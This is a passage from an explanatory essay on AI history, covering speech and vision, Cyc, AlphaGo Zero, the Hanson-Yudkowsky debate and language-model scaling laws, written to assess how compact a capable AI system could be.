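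Later systems dropped the hidden Markov model and the pronunciation dictionary too. OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, learned directly from 680,000 hours of recordings paired with transcripts. It contains very little hand-written knowledge of speech beyond a representation of sound that spaces frequencies the way the ear does. Over nearly fifty years, people went from supplying almost all of a system's knowledge of speech by hand to supplying little more than the learning algorithm, while the amount of data grew enormously.

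### Vision

The best-known turning point in computer vision was the 2012 ImageNet contest. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs, then used them to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made a "top-5 error" if its five best guesses did not include the right category.

Before 2012 the strongest vision programs began with features that people had designed. For example, the histograms of oriented gradients method divides a picture into small squares and counts the edges running in each direction in each square. A standard learning algorithm then used these counts to choose a category. Both sides in 2012 therefore learned from the same labelled photographs, but they differed over whether people or the program should decide what to measure.

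AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, learned its own features. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best team. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network with an error of about 18% would still have won.

AlexNet used a lot of computation for a vision program of its time, but not for a research project. Krizhevsky trained each network for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Together, the cards could do at most about 3 trillion operations a second, so training one network took less than 2 × 10^18 FLOP. AlexNet was compact by most measures. Three people built it, the program was short, and the hardware fitted inside a desktop computer. It fell short only on data, since it depended on more than a million pictures that people had labelled.

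Krizhevsky and his colleagues also used human knowledge in designing their network. It used convolution, Brooks's main example of built-in human design. They also made extra training pictures by cropping photographs and flipping them left to right, which trained the network to label a cat and its mirror image the same way.

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far computer vision as a whole had moved toward compute-heavy general methods. They sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. They had three language models score each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as whether the work relied more on learning than on human engineering and whether its methods would improve with more computation. The scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, fastest between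 2015 and 2020. The score for using search over hand-made rules of thumb did not rise similarly.

In 2017, each extra point on the combined 50-point scale was associated with about 20% more citations. But the combined score accounted for at most 17% of the variation in citations in any single year, and almost none in 2021.

Yousefi and Collins acknowledge that no human experts checked the scores. The three models agreed reasonably well on four of the questions and hardly at all on whether papers favoured fundamental principles. The flat score for search is particularly hard to interpret because the instructions listed gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, as a kind of search. By that definition, search should have spread along with deep learning, so the models were probably responding to how authors described their work. The study is decent evidence that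 vision researchers changed their approach, but an approach's popularity is weaker evidence that it works than results in a contest such as ImageNet.

The field has since moved further towards general systems. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that until 2022 the leading topics at CVPR were specific to vision, such as sharpening images or detecting objects in 3D. Papers on models that combine vision with language rose from almost none in 2020 to about 70 in 2025. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of 26,104 abstracts from three conferences, found that a large fraction of papers now centre on multimodal training, general-purpose reasoning or generation, and efficiency.

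Vision researchers still disagree about what counts as hand-written knowledge. Vincent Sitzmann has argued that three-dimensional models of scenes are a human invention of the kind Sutton warned about. Brown IVL's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) accepts that the bitter lesson has held in vision, but replies that three-dimensional shape is a physical property that instruments such as CT scanners can measure. Whether a system works with three-dimensional shape could affect how much data it needs. Some programs that generate three-dimensional objects learned from fewer than a million examples, whereas image generators learn from billions of pictures. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the gap suggests that the right kind of input may greatly reduce the data needed.

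### Common sense

Cyc was the largest attempt to write knowledge into a computer by hand. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, began it in 1984. He wanted to give a computer the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it, such as the fact that people own what they buy.

Cyc's staff wrote this knowledge in a formal language based on logic. To record that Bob is an engineer, they would link a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineers with the relation "works as". An inference engine then chains together facts and rules to prove new facts. If Cyc also has a rule that engineers have technical training, it can conclude that Bob has some. Because facts can conflict, Cyc divides them into contexts. Dracula can then be a vampire in the context of a novel, even though vampires don't exist.

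Lenat thought that programs learn slowly because they know so little, so he planned for people to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand until it knew enough to ask questions and read for itself. Cyc never reached the stage where it would mostly teach itself. After something like 2,000 person-years of work, it held about 25 million facts and rules and 40,000 kinds of relation. That is about 50 facts and rules per person per working day.

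Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Cyc in their 2008 debate. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible and admired the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of what the project had collected. He allowed that other architectures might work better, but he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, translated into their own formats, if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought.

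Yudkowsky thought Cyc held almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string and asking what it could still do. Deep Blue would play exactly as well. Cyc would make the same deductions, since logic doesn't depend on names, but a reader would no longer be tempted to think it understood engineers. Yudkowsky granted that Cyc might understand the word "four" and some simple mathematics, and called the rest "bogus". In 2011 he said the case for Cyc had grown weaker each year. By then Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

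Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Its company still has customers, who value being able to inspect each step of its reasoning, but the leading AI systems learned common sense from text without needing Cyc's database. So Hanson's prediction about importing it was wrong. His broader view, that an AI needs a vast amount of content, did much better, because language models absorb far more content than Cyc held. His mistake was accepting Lenat's view of how an AI would get its first large stock of knowledge.

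Cyc is also a poor example to use against compact designs, since it was nearly the opposite of one. It needed little hardware but an enormous amount of hand-written content and a large staff working for decades. Someone who believed in 2008 that AGI would come from a short learning program should have expected Cyc to fail.

### How much did computing power contribute?

These histories show which methods won but not how much of the improvement came from faster computers. Thompson and colleagues tried to measure this in five areas: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each, they collected records of systems' performance and computing power, and fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The line's slope gives the improvement that went with a tenfold increase in computing power. They also calculated how much of the variation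 in performance the line accounts for, where 100% would mean that computing power alone predicts performance perfectly.

| Area | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Variation accounted for | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather (forecasts 3 to 7 days ahead) | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94% | 18–22 for each forecast length |
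| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP only) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

Steady gains required repeatedly multiplying computing power. For example, going from ten to a hundred machines improves a chess program about as much as going from one to ten. Thompson and colleagues concluded that computing power accounts for at least half of the improvement in these areas, and that progress will slow if computing power stops getting cheaper.

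The percentages measure how closely performance tracked computing power, not how much of the progress faster computers caused. Imagine a chess program that gains 20 Elo points every year from faster hardware and another 20 from better methods. A line fitted to its strength and computing power would account for nearly all the variation in strength, even though hardware caused only half of the gain. Thompson and colleagues recognize part of this problem, since they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They defend a causal reading by pointing out that engineers in these fields run experiments, such as giving a weather model twice as long to compute, and that organizations would hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on hardware that didn't help. These are good reasons to think computing power matters, but they don't show that it caused 88%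 of the improvement in chess. The modern program that could reach Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC suggests that better methods played a much larger role.

The oil and protein figures are weaker still. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate computing power. The team had hoped to study four oil companies but had usable data for only one, BP. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that implies a gain of about 228 points in a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The model avoids this impossible result only by also assuming that the success rate would fall by 14 points a year if computing power stayed the same.

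Even taken at face value, the study offers little evidence that human knowledge lost to computation. Weather forecasters used their supercomputers to solve physics equations that people had worked out, and oil companies did the same with equations for how waves travel through rock. In both fields, more computing power made human knowledge more useful. Like the rule about rotating molecules, these equations are exact or nearly so, and a faster computer can apply them in finer detail.

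The chess estimate also helps measure the value of learning. If a tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, then the 250-point advantage of Stockfish's network over its old formulas was equivalent to slightly more than a tenfold increase. The learned evaluation therefore saved computation during play, while the heavy computation went into producing the data it learned from.

### What was on the losing side?

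The methods that search and learning outperformed include an expert's rules for choosing chess moves, formulas for evaluating positions, a group of speech modules, hand-designed descriptions of edges, and a large database of facts. People wrote most of the important content in each. Given that record, anyone would need an unusual argument to expect AGI to come from hand-written content.

None of the losing systems was a small program that learned efficiently. Yudkowsky's and Carmack's expectations are about programs that acquire their own knowledge, and such programs usually won. Some of the winners, including Harpy and AlexNet, were also fairly compact.

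The strongest evidence here against a small learner comes from comparing AlexNet with its ancestor, LeNet-5. Yann LeCun and colleagues published LeNet-5, a convolutional network that could read handwritten digits, in 1998. It had about 60,000 weights, while AlexNet had about 60 million. AlexNet trained in much the same way, with a few refinements, so most of the difference was scale. Researchers had the main insight for well over a decade before they had the computers and labelled pictures to make it work on ordinary photographs. This counts against the idea that insight alone is enough, at least for that method, but it doesn't rule out a different method that would have needed less computing power or data.

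Compact learners were also rarely tested, because nobody had a general one. This is modest evidence against them, since researchers had strong reasons to look for one during the decades when computers were slow and expensive, and they did not find it. But most of them were not looking very hard, because they spent much of that time writing knowledge into their programs by hand.

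## What did AlphaGo Zero show, and why did the two sides read it differently?

In October 2017, the AI company DeepMind published the closest thing yet to a test of a compact learner. Its program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games, and after 40 days of training it was stronger than every earlier player, human or machine. Within days, Yudkowsky cited the result as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson, and Hanson replied that it showed very little.

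### Go before AlphaGo Zero

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround more of the board than their opponent. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, so the computation needed to look ahead grows even faster with each move. Positions are also harder to judge. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but Go has no count that simple. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn what they needed to know.

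GnuGo, a free program built on older search methods, played like a middling amateur. The next generation of Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006 and doesn't need a formula for judging positions. The program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts who wins, and gives more of the later games to the moves that have done best so far. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) rated GnuGo at 431 Elo and Crazy Stone, one of the best of the newer programs, at 1,929 in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and GnuGo on one, so better methods were not the only cause of the gap in their ratings. The newer programs also used hand-made patterns and learned to predict which moves human experts would play.

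The same paper introduced AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves in 160,000 games between strong amateurs, and it was right 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions in the program's own games. It judged a position almost as accurately as playing it out a hundred times with the first network, with 15,000 times less computation. People still supplied some Go knowledge by hand, such as whether a stone could escape from a "ladder", a chase that can run across the board. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

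### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero had one network instead of two, and it did without human games, hand-made features and quick random games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value v, between −1 and 1, that predicts who will win. Its weights start out random, so at first these outputs are useless.
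2. A search improves on them. It runs 1,600 simulations, each following a line of play until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. At every step, it chooses the move with the highest Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N). Here Q is the average value found beyond that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, T is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the search has neglected. If c is 1 and T is 100, an untried move with a probability of 10% gets a bonus of 1, but only 0.1 if nine simulations have already tried it. The share of simulations that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favour stronger moves than the network's own.
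3. The program plays a whole game against itself, using π to choose its moves. The rules then determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training changes the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to π and its value v closer to z. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

Training stays grounded in the real game because the rules determine each game's result, z, whatever the network predicted. After three hours, the program captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it understood the basics of territory and of which groups of stones could survive, and after 70 hours it played balanced, complicated games. It discovered corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer some new ones. It learned ladders surprisingly late, though they are one of the first things people learn.

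Search remained important after training. The trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 when it used search.

### Four chips to play, thousands to train

DeepMind rated four versions of the program, giving each five seconds a move. Two of them ran on many machines at once, using graphics processors (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for neural networks.

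| Version | What people supplied | Chips used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games and hand-made features | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games and hand-made features | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games and hand-made features | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | The rules, the grid layout and the board's symmetries | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

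After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that such systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". The ratings support a more modest conclusion, because most of the improvement came from better learning and search, which also worked well with human knowledge. AlphaGo Master had the same architecture, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above AlphaGo Master.

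Later versions of AlphaGo needed much less hardware to play. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives the chips' rated power as more than 40,000 watts for the 2015 version, about 10,000 for the 2016 version, and far less for the last two. But the four TPUs that AlphaGo Zero used in matches only ran the finished program. Training the network took 64 GPUs, and producing the practice games took much more hardware. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million of these games in its first three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is more than 12 years of search, so about 1,500 searches had to run at once. If each search used four TPUs, as in matches, DeepMind needed about 6,000 TPUs.

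DeepMind did report how much hardware it used to train AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, even though, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use the symmetries of the Go board.

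The blog post *Truth From Zero?* reports widespread criticism of how DeepMind set up the chess program Stockfish for its match against AlphaZero. Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, no library of openings, and little memory for storing positions. These complaints cast doubt on the margin of victory, but AlphaZero had still learned superb chess from the rules alone. *Learning to Play* credits it as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. The generality was in the design, however, because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and nothing the chess copy learned helped the Go copy.

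### One more tool, or a sign of things to come?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as support for the view that architecture matters more than accumulated knowledge. ("Foom" was the debaters' word for one AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else.) As he understood Hanson's view, an AI could not improve rapidly because it would have to acquire humanity's knowledge field by field. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Yudkowsky recalled arguing that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought events had proved him right.

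Yudkowsky had other reasons too. The design had become simpler as it became stronger. One laboratory had pulled far ahead without depending on specialized components from many other companies. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing any human, without any AI redesigning itself. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress. He also granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he pointed out that people had needed centuries to learn Go in the same closed system, and AlphaGo Zero had overtaken them in three days.

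Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms put lists in order better than anyone can, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes better predictions than people in many fields. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted it was the last one needed, or nearly the last. In his experience, programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the most broadly capable systems, and that one capable program that mainly used one simple tool was little evidence of how complex those systems would be.

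Yudkowsky was right about Go, because a better design made human knowledge of the game unnecessary, and that knowledge was the kind of content Hanson valued. DeepMind's tests also suggest that the important insights were large. Combining the two networks into one and switching to a residual network each added about 600 Elo points. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

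But AlphaGo Zero still needed content, which it had to produce by playing 29 million games over 40 days. As Rogers observed about games in general, a program can't produce facts about the world by playing them, and an AGI would need a great many such facts.

Later work also weakened Yudkowsky's point about one laboratory pulling ahead. Within two years, Facebook's ELF OpenGo and the volunteer project Leela Zero had reproduced DeepMind's method, and an independent developer had made it work with far less computation. Hanson had expected laggards to catch up in this way.

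Hanson's comparison with sorting understates the result. Earlier Go and chess programs were complicated combinations of the kind he described, and one fairly simple design replaced most of their parts in three games. That is some evidence that simple designs can handle problems that once seemed to require complicated ones. It is weak evidence about AGI, because most jobs lack the exact rules, clear results and unlimited practice that all three games offer. A simple system that did many unrelated jobs would have been a much better test, but nobody had one in 2017. In his reply, Hanson also repeated his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long.

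### Which kinds of compactness does it support?

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a capable program can have short code. Its learning cycle takes a page or two to describe and contains almost nothing about Go beyond the rules. It is also fairly good evidence that such a program can rest on few insights, though it depended on older ideas. Monte Carlo tree search was about a decade old, residual networks came from image recognition, and the idea of repeatedly evaluating and improving a strategy dates from at least 1960. The team was also small, with 17 authors on the paper, although they could draw on Google's chips and engineers.

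Whether AlphaGo Zero needed less data than people do depends on whether games it played against itself count as data. It used no human games, but it learned from far more games than any person could play. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay calculated that someone who plays two games a day for 60 years plays about 44,000, and AlphaGo Zero played more than a hundred times as many in three days. Others objected that players also learn from teachers, problems and discussion. The count of 44,000 games therefore understates what people learn from, but the objection also means that people need less practice when they can learn from what others already know.

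AlphaGo Zero gives least support to the idea that AGI could run on small hardware. Thousands of chips produced its training games, and even the machine used for matches had four first-generation TPUs, each capable of up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. Their combined peak speed exceeded Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations a second for the whole human brain, although the program played only Go.

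Training soon took much less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which David Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo started from random play and learned only from its own games. It surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 GPUs of the same kind for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, which is about 50 times as much computation. Wu estimated that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years.

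One of Wu's improvements varied how long the program searched before each move. Each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so playing quickly produces more results in the same time. But only thorough searches give good examples of which moves to play, so KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest. Another improvement trained the network to predict who would own each point on the board at the end of the game. If the program lost because it had misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner showed where the mistake was, which the result alone did not.

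Wu removed his main improvements one at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength. Four general improvements each sped up training by a factor of 1.25 to 1.6, or about 3.6 together. Two that used knowledge of Go sped it up by factors of 1.65 and 1.55, or about 2.6 together. Multiplying all six factors gives 9.1. Wu thought this was an underestimate because some techniques were still becoming more useful when his two-day tests ended, and he attributed part of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

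KataGo's efficiency came from many modest improvements, which is closer to Hanson's picture of progress than AlphaGo Zero's two jumps of 600 points. The Go-specific improvements also qualify the bitter lesson, since human knowledge of the game still saved computation when Wu added it to a learning system. More importantly for compact designs, a success that took enormous scale led within two years to one that needed only a few machines. Wu also reported that several people had used his code to reach strong amateur level within days on a single GPU. But he already knew that the basic recipe worked, because DeepMind's expensive runs had established it.

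People then used much of the saved compute to train stronger programs. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later KataGo networks trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the original. The same paper describes programs trained to exploit KataGo, which beat it by drawing it into serious blunders. Human experts could then beat it with the same tricks. So even an enormous amount of self-play left weaknesses in KataGo's play.

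### Messier games

In Go, both players see the whole board and take turns, with time to think before each move. In the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only part of the map and act continuously, often for half an hour or more. DeepMind and OpenAI built programs for these games soon after AlphaGo Zero, and both programs relied more on human help than AlphaGo Zero had.

AlphaGo Zero's most striking feature, learning without human examples, did not carry over to AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating nearly a million recorded human games. It then improved by playing against a league of other versions of itself, but its training still penalized it for straying too far from human play. In January 2019 it won ten games against two professionals before losing one to one of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz (Fortune, 2019). Later that year it outranked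 99.8% of active human players.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, started from random play and learned by playing against itself. Some later accounts of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate wrongly group it with AlphaStar as a program that needed human games to get started. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, team OG, 2–0. OpenAI's researchers still helped it by designing rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, writing fixed rules for some decisions, including which items to buy, and limiting the game to 17 of its more than 100 characters.

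Training OpenAI Five took ten months and about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 30,000 times as much computation as training one of AlexNet's networks. Learning from self-play worked in a much messier game than Go, but it took a great deal of computation and a good deal of hand-made guidance. OpenAI then trained a second version from scratch with the final design. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the new version won more than 98% of its games against the original.

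## What do scaling laws say about how small a capable system can be?

The records from Go and Dota 2 show how much computation particular programs used, but not how much worse a program one-tenth the size would have done. Scaling laws estimate this with formulas, fitted to many trained models, that relate a model's error to its size, training data and compute. The best-known ones describe large language models, and they give the clearest numbers for how much worse a smaller learner does.

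### How researchers measure a scaling law

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69. To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each one's loss on text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results.

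Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this with transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As long as nothing else limited the model, the loss followed power laws. It was proportional to each quantity raised to a fixed power, which was −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much compute.

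The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers and about the same number of parameters.

A scaling law also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training a transformer takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that, with ten times the compute, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. In one of their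 methods, they trained models of many sizes with the same compute and plotted the final loss against model size. Loss was higher at both ends of the range, and the lowest point between them marked the best size for that amount of compute.

Part of the disagreement came from the schedule on which developers normally shrink the adjustments to the weights during a training run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every amount of text, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Better measurement alone had led them to recommend a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

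Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

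Some of these constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The published constants missed many of the points, and the reported uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken more than 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13%, and the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They imply that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was, whereas the original values implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that Chinchilla's practical advice still holds under various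 changes to the analysis.

Both the individual constants and the formula remain uncertain. The standard error of B is more than half of B. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their results, so fitting only small models gave different predictions from fitting larger ones. *Skaling* (2026) reports a revised formula that, when fitted to a restricted set of runs, made errors about a sixth as large on runs far outside that set. This advantage nearly disappeared when the full set of runs was used. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that these "laws" lack the centuries of precise experiments behind physical laws, and that their form may partly reflect how researchers fit them.

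### A model a thousand times smaller

The corrected formula gives the following losses for a model of Chinchilla's size and for one with a thousandth of its parameters, both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Part of the loss | 70 billion parameters | 70 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability of text, E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size, A/N^α | 0.081 | 0.901 |
| Penalty for limited data, B/D^β | 0.075 | 0.075 |
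| Total | 1.97 | 2.79 |

Shrinking the model a thousandfold multiplies the size penalty by 1,000^0.3478, or about 11. The figure for the small model is an extrapolation, because the original runs used at most about 500 billion tokens.

Even with unlimited text, the small model's loss would still be 2.72. The formula implies that a transformer of this kind would need at least about 11 billion parameters to match Chinchilla, however much text it was trained on. A model with 20 billion parameters could match it with about 16 trillion tokens, but training it would take more than three times Chinchilla's compute. A developer can therefore get a smaller finished model by using more compute in training, but only up to a point. This helps someone who wants to run a capable system on modest hardware, but not a small team that has to train one.

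The rise in loss from 1.97 to 2.79 is larger than it looks, because most of each figure is unpredictability that no model can remove. Above that floor, the small model's loss is six times the large model's. On an average token, the large model gives the correct next token about 2.3 times the probability that the small one does. Over 100 tokens, this ratio compounds to more than 10^35.

A model's average loss may also barely change when it learns an important skill. Suppose one token in 200 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(90)/200, or about 0.02. Small gains in reliability also make a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a fifty-step task without a mistake about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds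 about 61% of the time.

On a collection of ordinary web pages, Chinchilla's loss was only about 3.5% lower than Gopher's. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Loss is useful for comparing models of one family, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. Nobody has established what loss an AGI would need, or whether a low enough loss would be sufficient, so the formula cannot give a minimum size for AGI even among transformers.

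### Reinforcement learning

These formulas describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems with checkable answers. The success rate on such problems cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve described their results well:

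R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute needed for half the total gain, and s is the steepness. The study used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time in all. In its largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted performance over the next 50,000.

The ceiling depended on the training method as well as the problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, which Khatri and colleagues linked to the bitter lesson. Model size also helped a great deal. A much larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

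The benefit of size may level off. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained 63 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Larger models learned more from the same compute and from the same number of problems, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because it could take more training steps. Training on mathematics only slightly improved the models at writing code and answering science questions, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. A scaling law for one skill is therefore of little use for predicting how much compute general ability requires.

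The gains from reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it would solve puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. In a separate test on mathematics, a model with a billion parameters also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining. But for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

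AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because even random play produces a winner. Shen and colleagues note that this is not yet practical for reasoning in language, where a model with random weights has an enormous number of possible outputs and almost never earns a reward. For now, a language model has to learn from human examples before it can learn from experience.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning outside language, too, the best model size grows as a power of the training compute, so a need for larger networks isn't limited to text.

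Predictions become less reliable outside the training domain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a formula in which every tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Both fitted the early results almost equally well, but only the S-curve has a ceiling. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code flattened out. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports steady gains for each multiplication of reinforcement learning compute, but such gains cannot show where the ceiling is, or how large a model would need to be to get past it.

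### Can a small model make up for its size by thinking longer?

Another option is to use more compute on each answer by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning or make many attempts. If this worked without limit, a small model could replace a large one for anyone willing to wait.

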